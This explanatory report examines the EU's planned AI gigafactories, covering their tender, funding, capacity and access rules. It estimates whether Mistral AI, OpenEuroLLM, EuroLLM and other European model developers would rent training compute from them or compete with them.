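# Who would train AI models on the EU's AI gigafactories: Mistral AI, OpenEuroLLM and other European developers

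## What is an EU AI gigafactory, and who will be allowed to use it?

An AI gigafactory is a very large computing centre for artificial intelligence that companies will build and run with European Union support. Public bodies will buy part of its computing time in advance, and the operator will sell the rest. The EU wants up to seven of these centres, none of which exists yet. It wants European organisations to use them for training, the long computation in which a model learns patterns from data, and for inference, in which a finished model answers requests.

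The EU already supports 19 smaller centres, called AI factories, which give researchers, start-ups and firms access to AI supercomputers and technical help. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, defines a gigafactory as having at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful AI factory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the power of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 processors, as the baseline. That puts the minimum at 75,000 H100 equivalents for a medium-sized gigafactory and 100,000 for a large one. H100 equivalents measure computing power, so an operator that buys newer, faster processors can reach the minimum with far fewer chips.

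### The tender and its timetable

The European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. At the time, it planned three to five sites with 100,000 chips each, the trade site BeBeez reported. In January 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/150, which provided the legal basis for the gigafactories and gave EuroHPC the job of supporting them. By the time EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July 2026, the number of sites had grown to seven and the minimum size of most had shrunk.

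The tender has two lots. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the countries that offered to host a site under each.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in Phase 1, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size in Phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
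| EU money per site, Phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Possible hosts | Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Both lots originally had a deadline of 12 November. The Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the report dates from 22 October and consortia of this size have little reason to file three weeks early. The second extension is more informative, because EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes it to member states that still had to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. It moved the Lot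 1 deadline into February and left the Lot 2 deadline at 3 December.

Most sites could realistically open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) promised selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months, but it predates both extensions. If evaluation and contract talks on Lot 2 last until spring 2027, the 18 months would end in autumn 2028. Lot 1 would follow around the start of 2029. A consortium can commit to an earlier date, and one that already has a building with power might meet it.

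Even then, a site has to reach only its Phase 1 size, which for Lot 1 is roughly the capacity of another JUPITER supercomputer. Phase 2 cannot receive EU money before 2028, and consortia then have up to 12 months to expand. A full-size gigafactory before 2029 would need a consortium willing to buy the extra chips without waiting for public funds, which the rules allow.

### Who pays

EuroHPC estimates that each site will need an investment of €4–5 billion or more. The regulation allowed public support as either a direct contribution to the cost of the computing equipment or an advance purchase of computing time of equivalent value, but the tender kept only the advance purchase. Payments start once the site has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and continue for five years. The consortium therefore has to raise the construction money itself, though it can show lenders a contract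 with a very reliable customer.

The regulation caps the EU's share at 17% of the cost of computing equipment, and participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. In an earlier set of answers, EuroHPC JU counted chips, memory, storage, networking, racks, dedicated cooling and software as equipment, but not the building or general utilities.

For a site with €4 billion of equipment, the EU could buy computing time worth up to €680 million, and the states would have to buy at least as much. If each bought €680 million, the total would be €1.36 billion, or 34% of the equipment cost. The consortium would have to earn back the other €2.64 billion from paying customers, along with the cost of the building, electricity and staff.

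Only a Lot 2 site could receive €680 million, because the EU's ceiling for a Lot 1 site is €500 million over both phases. Only the first €200 million is firm, and the remaining €480 million belongs to Phase 2.

The €30 billion headline figure for the gigafactories consists of €5 billion from the EU, €5 billion from national governments and €20 billion of hoped-for private investment. The EU has committed €1 billion of its share from its current budget, which ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget and on several later decisions, including the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. About €2 billion of the public money is firm. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) points out that most of the €30 billion is not guaranteed.

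### The bidders are operators

The consortia are competing to run gigafactories, which is a different business from training models in them. For example, the French bid, AION, is led by Scaleway, the cloud subsidiary of the telecoms group Iliad, whose role is to rent out machines. The partners include the supercomputer maker Bull and the chip designer SiPearl, which would mainly be suppliers. They also include the public research institute Inria; GENCI, the agency that provides French researchers with supercomputing; and Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's AI models. These three could plausibly bring users or be users themselves. A developer such as Mistral AI, which is building its own data centres, would be a customer of AION if it used it at all.

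AION is also much larger than its lot requires. It aims for 200 megawatts and 288,000 H100 equivalents spread over several clusters, nearly four times the Phase 2 minimum for Lot 1. The Next Web puts the cost of the bid at €10 billion. Agence Europe reported that France has so far promised to buy €100 million of computing time for public administrations, including research and hospitals. If the EU later paid its full €500 million and France matched it, public purchases would cover only about a tenth of the cost, and AION would have to find private customers for nearly all the rest.

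The Spanish-Portuguese project centres on Móra la Nova in Catalonia, and its Spanish members are Telefónica, the builder ACS, the bank Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing, the state investment company SETT and the Catalan government, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). On 21 October, six weeks before their deadline, the two countries still had no agreement, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).

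*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) lists the bidders as Nokia, Telia, Skeleton, Verda and Nscale. They include another kind of operator, as Verda and Nscale are neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

### Who gets the computing time

Access depends on who paid for the computing time. Public buyers receive time in proportion to what they paid, and the EU and the states each decide how to use their own share.

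Users of the EU's share of computing time must be based in a member state or in a country associated with one of the relevant EU programmes. Access is free for public bodies, for small and medium-sized firms and scale-ups doing their own innovation work, and for industrial users whose applications grow out of EU-funded research. The regulation also allows EuroHPC to hold a Europe-wide competition and give free time to projects that develop open frontier models, but it does not require EuroHPC to do so or reserve any hours for these projects.

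Only part of the public share can be used for training, because the tender's first contracts divide the time between types of service. In Lot 2, 60% goes to raw computing and development platforms, on which a team can train a model, and 40% to ready-made AI services for administrations and small firms. In Lot 1, the split is half and half. The contracting authorities can shift the mix by up to 10% at the start and renegotiate it later.

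A large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks without interruption. The operator must try to supply them in what EuroHPC JU calls a "single, undivided allocation", but only on a best-efforts basis, alongside its commercial work. A public project that has been granted plenty of computing hours could therefore still have to wait until enough chips are free at the same time.

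The rest of the capacity is for sale. Bidders have to show that buyers exist, and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists letters of intent, memoranda of understanding and contracts signed in advance as evidence that counts. A letter of intent commits its signatory to almost nothing, so it is much weaker evidence than a signed contract, which a bank can lend against.

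Gigafactories therefore depend heavily on anchor customers, large customers whose long-term commitments let an operator finance a data centre before building it. The EU and the states are to be one such customer. The tender allows others from anywhere in the world and expressly includes hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A hyperscaler could lease part of a gigafactory, run it independently and resell it to its own clients, and the sovereignty conditions that bind the rest of the site may not apply to those services. Critics say this contradicts the scheme's aim of reducing dependence on these same companies.

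The clause has limits. A company under EU control must coordinate each project, and the operator must screen all the site's end users, including a hyperscaler's clients. If a non-EU entity's access raises concerns about security or strategic interests, a public governance body must approve it first. Bidders that start with a few large customers must also present a plan, with dates, for expanding the customer base to the European AI sector. Still, a gigafactory could mostly serve a handful of global cloud companies in its first years without breaking any rule.

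A European developer can therefore get access in two ways. It can qualify for public computing time, which is scarce but may be free, or it can pay the market price and compete with every other customer. The tender does not reserve commercial capacity for companies that train models in Europe.

### How much training a gigafactory could do

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A standard approximation gives the total:

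training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, from which it learns. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 took about twice as much.

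An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At that rate, 100,000 H100 equivalents perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

The largest training runs now use far more compute than GPT-4's did. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger. The table shows how long each run would take if it used the whole site.

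| Size in H100 equivalents | 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4 scale) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (Lot 1, Phase 1) | 12 days | 19 months |
| 40,000 (Lot 2, Phase 1) | 7 days | 12 months |
| 75,000 (Lot 1, Phase 2) | 4 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 (Lot 2, Phase 2) | 3 days | 5 months |
| 288,000 (AION's full plan) | 1 day | 7 weeks |

A full-size gigafactory could repeat a frontier training run from 2025 if one developer used all of it for months. A run ten times larger would take four years on a site of the minimum Lot 2 size and about 16 months at AION's planned size. Even 16 months is long for a company whose competitors release new models every few months.

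No developer using publicly funded computing time would get the whole site. In Phase 1 of a Lot 2 project, the EU and the host state together spend at least €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. Bidders set the hourly price. If they charged €2 per H100-equivalent hour, an assumption made only for illustration, €80 million would buy 40 million GPU hours a year, about 11% of what 40,000 chips can supply. About 24 million of those hours would go to the services suited to training, and a 10^25 FLOP training run uses about 7 million.

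On those numbers, the public share of a large site could support three GPT-4-sized runs a year if its users put all their training hours into them. A single run on the scale of Grok 4 would use more than 14 years' worth of those hours.

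## Will Mistral AI rent gigafactory compute or build its own?

A European developer that wants to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 would have to buy most of its gigafactory time at the commercial price. Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 that develops general-purpose models, is the EU company most likely to want that much time. In October 2025, it was the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?*, a study of the gigafactories from the same month, also counted Mistral as Europe's only leading AI lab.

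Since then, Mistral has trained a larger model in its own data centres and started renting out computing power to other companies. It could therefore become a gigafactory's best customer or one of its main competitors, but it looks more likely to compete for the first few years.

### How far Mistral is from the frontier

Mistral's current flagship, Mistral Large 4, came out as a preview on 6 October 2026. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, which Mistral published at the end of that month. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) rounds the chip count to 4,000 and says the training took roughly two months.

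Those figures allow a rough estimate of the training compute. At the 16-bit precision common in training, a Grace Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Mistral's cluster was equivalent to about 9,500 H100s. If it ran at 40% of its peak speed for 60 days, it performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about what it took to train GPT-4.

That figure is probably a little high. A model with 49 billion active parameters would need nearly 70 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, more than developers of similar models have usually reported. Models that activate only some of their parameters also tend to use chips less efficiently. A range of 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP seems reasonable. Training Grok 4 took 25 to 50 times as much.

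Test results show a gap too. The independent tester Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. The preview of Large 4 scored 38, behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The final version scores 26 on a newer edition of the index, ranking tenth of 23 models in a comparison described in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). The score fell because the edition changed; the model itself had improved. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 in November 2026.

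Large 4 is more competitive at programming. Mistral reports that it roughly ties with GLM-5.3, the leading Chinese open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's coding index, while using 47% fewer tokens per task. Between the preview and the final release, Mistral gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 28% to 41%.

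Mistral says it sees no sign that these gains are levelling off. Maier fairly objects that this is a forecast and not a result, but a gain of 13 points in three weeks suggests that the model could still have used more compute when Mistral released it. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Franzen that larger models will follow and that he expects performance to improve as the company expands its training capacity. Mistral clearly wants more compute, but it is still an open question where it will get it.

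### Mistral Compute, from announcement to first customers

Mistral's answer so far is Mistral Compute, a cloud business that it approved in April 2025 and announced with Nvidia that June. Nvidia provides the chips and reference architectures, which are tested designs for connecting thousands of chips. Mistral adds its models, its training tools and the software that schedules jobs. Customers can rent anything from bare servers to a fully managed platform. Mistral (2025) promised "tens of thousands of GPUs" and rapid expansion after that.

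The launch partners included BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales, Veolia and the French railway company SNCF. Two other launch partners, Black Forest Labs and Kyutai, develop AI models.

Mistral's first racks of Grace Blackwell GB200 chips arrived in July 2025, according to its paper *The frontier AI cloud*, and the newer GB300 chips followed in December. The GB200 machines were serving live traffic by February 2026, and Mistral took on its first outside customers in March, 11 months after approving the project. The gigafactory consortia have 18 months from selection to opening, but they have to install far more chips than Mistral needed for its first customers.

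Mistral's training runs reflect this growth. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have about the same raw speed as H100s. It trained Large 4 on a cluster roughly three times as powerful.

### Running capacity and targets

Mistral's largest known site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In March 2026 it secured an $830 million loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for the site, or about $60,000 per chip (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). A smaller site at nearby Les Ulis was to add 10 MW in the second half of 2026, according to RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026). Mistral is working with the operator EcoDataCenter on a third site, at Borlänge in Sweden. Tech.eu's *Mistral boss calls for European unity in AI race* (2026) puts that investment at €1.2 billion.

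Mistral sometimes trains models and serves customers on the same infrastructure, as it did with Large 4 and its preview. It also offers outside customers capacity for both training and inference.

The table converts these plans into the unit used in the gigafactory tender. Apart from Mistral's two targets and the 10 MW at Les Ulis, the power figures are estimates. They assume that a GB300 needs about 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and that Borlänge costs as much per megawatt as AION, the French gigafactory bid. In each range, the lower figure assumes GB300 chips, and the higher one assumes newer chips that would give Mistral as much computing power per megawatt as AION plans to get.

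| | Power | H100 equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that trained Large 4 | about 11 MW | 9,500 | in use in 2026 |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, all 13,800 chips | about 40 MW | 34,500 | loan completed March 2026 |
| Les Ulis | 10 MW | 8,000–14,000 | planned for late 2026 |
| Borlänge | about 24 MW | 20,000–35,000 | announced February 2026 |
| Mistral's target for the end of 2027 | 200 MW | 170,000–290,000 | target |
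| Mistral's target for 2030 | up to 1 GW | 830,000–1.4 million | target |
| Medium gigafactory, Phase 1 / Phase 2 | | 25,000 / 75,000 | minimum in the tender |
| Large gigafactory, Phase 1 / Phase 2 | | 40,000 / 100,000 | minimum in the tender |

The first row, the only one confirmed by a finished model, probably overlaps with the second. Almost none of the full gigawatt existed in August 2026, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026).

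With all its chips installed, Bruyères-le-Châtel would be larger than a medium gigafactory has to be when it opens, but less than half the size a medium gigafactory must eventually reach. If Mistral used the whole site for one training run instead of serving customers, it could train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 14 months. A full-size large gigafactory could do it in five months.

If Mistral met its 2027 target of 200 MW, it would own roughly two to three times the minimum capacity of a full-size large gigafactory, more than six months before the first gigafactory is likely to open. It may well miss that date, because the three sites add up to about 75 MW and another 125 MW would have to come from extensions or other sites within 13 months. Even if it reached only half the target, it would have about as much computing power as a full-size gigafactory.

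In February 2025 the cloud company Fluidstack signed a memorandum with the French government for a 1 GW campus. Neither Mistral's timeline for Mistral Compute nor its August 2026 expansion plan mentions Fluidstack, so the campus should not count towards Mistral's capacity and is no reason to expect the gap to close.

### How Mistral pays for the expansion

At AION's cost per megawatt, Mistral's 2027 target would cost about €10 billion, and a full gigawatt about €50 billion. Mistral cannot pay for this from its own income. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year and spending €1 billion on research and development, according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* (2026).

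In August 2026 Mistral therefore began selling capacity in advance, as European Compute Units. A customer commits money now in return for several years of access to data centres that Mistral has yet to build. Customers can spend the units on any Mistral Compute product. Stanciuc, citing Mistral's technology chief Timothée Lacroix, writes that the commitment lasts about five years with no early exit. Mistral can show the contracts to lenders, while the customers bear the risk that it builds late. The gigafactories also rely on selling capacity in advance, with public bodies as the first customers.

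Five organisations have signed up:

- ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company
- Capgemini, a French IT services company
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group
- Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution

Mistral (2026) did not say how much any of them had committed, so it is hard to tell how much of the gigawatt they would pay for.

Two of the five are also weaker evidence of demand from ordinary European companies, though both will presumably use what they buy. ASML led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, so it has an interest in the data centres' success beyond its own need for computing time. Stanciuc makes this point and notes that neither company hides the connection. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the state, and its chief executive, Olivier Sichel, presented its decision partly as a matter of European independence.

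Mistral's largest known compute customer is the American company Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to use part of the GPU capacity that Mistral is developing in Europe, in a deal worth several billion dollars, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). A contract like this would help a gigafactory consortium seek bank financing. It also leaves Mistral less capacity for training, though the public figures do not show how much less.

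In September Mistral raised €3 billion in a round that Euronews' *Mistral AI erhält drei Milliarden Euro in Rekordrunde mit Samsung* (2026) links to the Korean electronics group Samsung. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) reported that the round valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier.

The new equity and the March loan total about €3.7 billion, a little over a third of what 200 MW would cost at AION's prices. Some of the equity will also go to salaries and research. Mistral could plausibly borrow much of the rest, using the Microsoft contract as security. The full gigawatt would be harder to finance because it would cost more than twice what the company is worth.

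### What Mistral has said about gigafactories

Mistral's *European AI*, a set of policy proposals from April 2026, calls for coordinated investment in European computing capacity, such as gigafactories. It also calls for long-term purchase commitments and for training clusters that public and private bodies would share. Of these proposals, the shared clusters come closest to making Mistral a tenant.

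Most of the other proposals would help Mistral as a seller of computing power. Governments would commit in advance to buying AI compute from European providers. Businesses would get a 20% tax credit for using certified European AI infrastructure, and small firms would get vouchers. Developers using more than a certain amount of compute to train a model in the EU would have to use certified infrastructure from EU-established providers, particularly for public-sector and other critical uses. These measures would also help a gigafactory operator, which would compete with Mistral for the same customers.

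Mensch's arguments also favour owning the machines. He told the French inquiry that growth in cloud computing now comes from AI, and that Europe should begin with the high-margin business of turning electricity into tokens, then expand into cheaper services. A company that follows this advice has little reason to rely on someone else's data centre. In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

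There appears to be no public record of Mistral as a member, supporter or named customer of any gigafactory bid. It is not among the reported partners of AION, the natural choice for a Paris company, or of the Spanish-Portuguese or Nordic-Baltic bids. This is not conclusive, because letters of intent are often confidential and the deadline for medium-sized sites, including the French one, is still two months away.

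### Tenant or rival

Mistral could rent gigafactory compute because it needs more than it has. Matching the largest training runs of 2025 would take at least 25 times the compute used for Large 4, and Microsoft and the holders of European Compute Units have a claim on part of the capacity Mistral is building. If the 2027 expansion runs late, renting a large block of chips at a gigafactory for a few months could be the quickest way to train the next model, and it would suit an operator with unused capacity.

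Mistral would probably have to pay the full price, though, because it has about 1,000 employees and the EU's limit for a small or medium-sized firm is 250. It might still get free access if it counts as a scale-up, or if EuroHPC holds the competition for open frontier models that the regulation allows. Large 4 might not qualify for such a competition. Its licence lets people download, modify and use the model commercially, but any company that offers it as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral, as Maier points out. The rules that would determine whether this is open enough do not exist yet.

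The case for Mistral as a rival rests on timing and on who its customers are. An organisation that signed up for European Compute Units in 2026 has committed part of its computing budget until about 2031, whereas the first gigafactories will probably open in late 2028. Mistral Compute's launch partners are the sort of companies that AION would have to win over, including Black Forest Labs and Kyutai, which could have used a gigafactory for training. The French state is backing both sides. It has promised to buy from AION and has made an undisclosed commitment to Mistral through Caisse des Dépôts.

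A shortage of compute would weaken this conflict. If European demand grows faster than supply, Mistral and the gigafactories could both sell all their capacity, and Mistral might also rent from a competitor. Large cloud companies already rent from competitors, for example in Microsoft's contract with Mistral.

Still, Mistral is spending its money on its own sites. It has already borrowed to buy chips and promised the capacity to customers, so it will try to fill its own data centres before paying another operator's margin. Renting from a gigafactory makes most sense as a fallback, for a single large training run or for a year when construction falls behind.

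Mistral could also earn money from the gigafactories without renting computing power from them. Part of the publicly purchased computing time is set aside for ready-made AI services, and operators will need models to provide these services. An operator that chose Large 4 would need a commercial licence from Mistral.

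## What could OpenEuroLLM and Europe's other model builders do with a gigafactory?

Most European developers other than Mistral train their models on EuroHPC's supercomputers, where they get computing time free of charge. OpenEuroLLM, one of the most prominent, is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and supercomputing centres that wants to build language models for all the EU's official languages and publish their training data and code as well as their parameters. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, a Finnish lab owned by the chip designer AMD, co-leads it.

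OpenEuroLLM's budget is reported as either €37.4 million or €52 million. The smaller figure is better supported. It appears in *OpenEuroLLM*, a page by ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the project's partners. It is also close to the 860 million Czech crowns (roughly €35 million) that Sedlák reports in *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma*. The EU contributes €20.65 million, according to the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*. The €52 million may include computing time or related projects, but there appears to be no public breakdown that explains it. At €37.4 million, OpenEuroLLM's budget equals about two weeks of Mistral's research and development budget for 2026.

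In December 2025 the project received over 10 million GPU hours on the supercomputers LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy, JUPITER in Germany and MareNostrum 5 in Spain. It was the first AI project to get this kind of strategic access at several EuroHPC centres, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025). Three months later, in OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still described "securing more compute for creating the final models" as a significant challenge.

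### Prelude 9B

OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026. It has 9.1 billion parameters, all active for each token. Its design closely follows Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The consortium trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, using 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs.

The training data covers 35 languages, but English, mathematics and code make up 80% of it. The remaining 2 trillion tokens are in the other languages. The consortium built its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to suit European languages.

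Anyone can download Prelude's parameters, intermediate versions saved during training, the code, the training logs and the evaluation results. The data for the last 2 trillion tokens is still missing, as GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) points out, so nobody outside the project can yet repeat the whole training run. Prelude is a base model, which continues a text but has not learned to follow instructions. A version that follows instructions is due within weeks.

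OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* ranks the consortium's model among the strongest of the open models it compares on multilingual tests of reading comprehension, grammar and general knowledge. In English, Prelude is broadly level with other fully open models of its size. The comparison includes the Swiss model Apertus 8B but none of the far larger frontier models. Prelude is a research tool for European languages and was not meant to compete with Mistral Large 4.

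### Four hours of a gigafactory

The usual approximation gives Prelude's training compute:

6 × 9.1 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 equivalents would perform that many operations in just under four hours.

No operator could run the job that way, though. A model learns in steps, and the chips have to combine their results after each step before starting the next. OpenEuroLLM planned about 1.2 million steps for Prelude, with 8.4 million tokens in each. To finish in four hours, 100,000 chips would have to complete a step every 11 milliseconds, and they would spend most of that time waiting for one another. Putting more text into each step would help only up to a point, because the model gains less and less from the extra text.

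A more realistic allocation would be about a thousand chips for a few weeks. At 40% utilisation, 1,024 H100s would take 15 days. Leonardo's older Nvidia A100 chips are about a third as fast, so the same number would take seven weeks.

By the same arithmetic, the 2025 grant of ten million GPU hours is small, since 100,000 chips would use it up in 100 hours, or about four days. Many of the hours are also on slower chips, so the grant provides even less computation than this suggests. The best evidence of LUMI's speed comes from TildeOpen, a model that the Latvian company Tilde trained there. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training took about 1.5 million GPU hours. The model's size and training data imply 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 250,000 GPU hours on H100s at 40% utilisation, so a GPU hour on LUMI delivered about a sixth as much computation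 as an H100 hour.

The split of OpenEuroLLM's hours among the four machines is not public. If each machine supplied a quarter of the hours, the grant would equal about 60 hours on a full-size gigafactory.

### Why a share would be enough

OpenEuroLLM could not afford a whole gigafactory and would have no use for one. At the illustrative price of €2 per H100-equivalent hour, its entire €37.4 million budget would buy less than eight days on 100,000 chips, with nothing left for staff. It has not needed a whole supercomputer so far, since Prelude used about 7% of Leonardo's GPUs.

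The consortium could train nine models like Prelude in a month with even 5% of a large gigafactory at full size, or 5,000 H100 equivalents. Most of its members are public universities and research centres, so they should qualify for free computing time from the EU's share. The consortium's fully open models would also be natural candidates if EuroHPC held a competition for open frontier models.

Larger models would use the most compute. OpenEuroLLM's next one will have 32 billion parameters, according to its *Prelude*. If the consortium trains it on 10 trillion tokens again, it will need 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 13 hours of a full-size site or about 1.3 million H100 hours. On Leonardo's chips, the same run would take over 4 million GPU hours, around 40% of the grant, and would last almost six months using 1,024 chips. That largely explains why Hajič was asking for more compute.

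The case for a gigafactory is much stronger for models with around 400 billion parameters. A dense model of that size, which uses every parameter for each token, would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same data. Training would take nearly two years on 1,024 H100s and a week on a full-size gigafactory. OpenEuroLLM has not announced a model on this scale.

Experiments also take a lot of compute. To find the best mix of languages, the consortium trained a range of models with 2 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens each. Training eleven of them takes about as much compute as training Prelude. The runs are independent, so an operator could fit them around larger jobs.

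Post-training, the work that turns a base model into a useful assistant, could use still more compute. AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026) lists handling long documents, following instructions, reasoning and using software tools as its team's goals in the project. Reinforcement learning for reasoning can take a lot of computing time, but much of that time goes into generating attempts at a task, which separate groups of chips can do. Gigafactory operators promise large undivided blocks of chips only on a best-efforts basis, but that would matter less for this work.

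However, more compute cannot fully make up for a lack of text. Tilde had 397 billion tokens of English training text, but only 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.3 billion of Irish. It repeated the scarce text up to about 2.5 times and trained on an even mix of languages at the beginning and end of the run. In human evaluations, its model produced up to ten times fewer language errors than Google's Gemma 2, an open-weight model of similar size. Careful work on the data may therefore improve models for Europe's smaller languages more than a tenfold increase in compute would. Compute can also help produce text. OpenEuroLLM and the separate EuroLLM project have used AI to translate English training data into languages such as Swedish, Icelandic and Hungarian, and a gigafactory could translate much more.

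### The project will probably end first

OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 as a three-year project, so it should end in early 2028, months before the first gigafactories are likely to open. The consortium will not train a model on one unless the project is extended or followed by a successor.

New public supercomputers could help sooner than the gigafactories. Alice Recoque, Europe's second exascale system, meaning one that can perform at least 10^18 high-precision operations per second, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC and six countries have also ordered LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine for Finland, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*. A project that needs a few million GPU hours could use either machine instead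 of a gigafactory.

### Other language models and private labs

EuroLLM, a smaller consortium that includes the universities of Lisbon, Edinburgh and Paris-Saclay, trained EuroLLM-22B on MareNostrum 5 and released it in December 2025. The model covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports 22.6 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens. These figures imply almost exactly the same training compute as Prelude's.

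EuroLLM has since won 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER to add speech, images and video, according to the University of Edinburgh. JUPITER's chips are about as fast as H100s, so a full-size gigafactory could do the same amount of computing in about 20 hours.

Private labs might use more, but little suggests that they plan to do it at a gigafactory:

- Black Forest Labs, a German company, develops image-generation models.
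- Kyutai is a non-profit lab in Paris known for its speech models. It has a connection to the French gigafactory bid, because Scaleway's parent company, Iliad, co-founded it in 2023.
- Aleph Alpha, a German company, turned in 2024 from competing on general-purpose models towards software for businesses and governments. Its research arm is a partner in OpenEuroLLM.

None of the three is among the reported partners of AION, the Spanish-Portuguese project or the Nordic-Baltic bid. Kyutai looks like the most plausible tenant because of its connection to Iliad, but that is an inference from ownership, not evidence of a deal.

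### The EU's contest for a frontier model

The EU has also awarded computing time through contests. In the first, the Large AI Grand Challenge of 2024, four start-ups shared €1 million and 8 million computing hours, according to LUMI. The contest supported the Dragon LLM project, whose first model in a new design has just 3.6 billion parameters.

The second contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, was much more ambitious. It asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, and in June 2026 the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium. The Milan company Domyn leads the consortium, with two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation as partners. According to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), the model will be open source and cover all 24 official EU languages. 葉 (2026), in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, reports that it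 will have about 500 billion parameters and be released in 2027.

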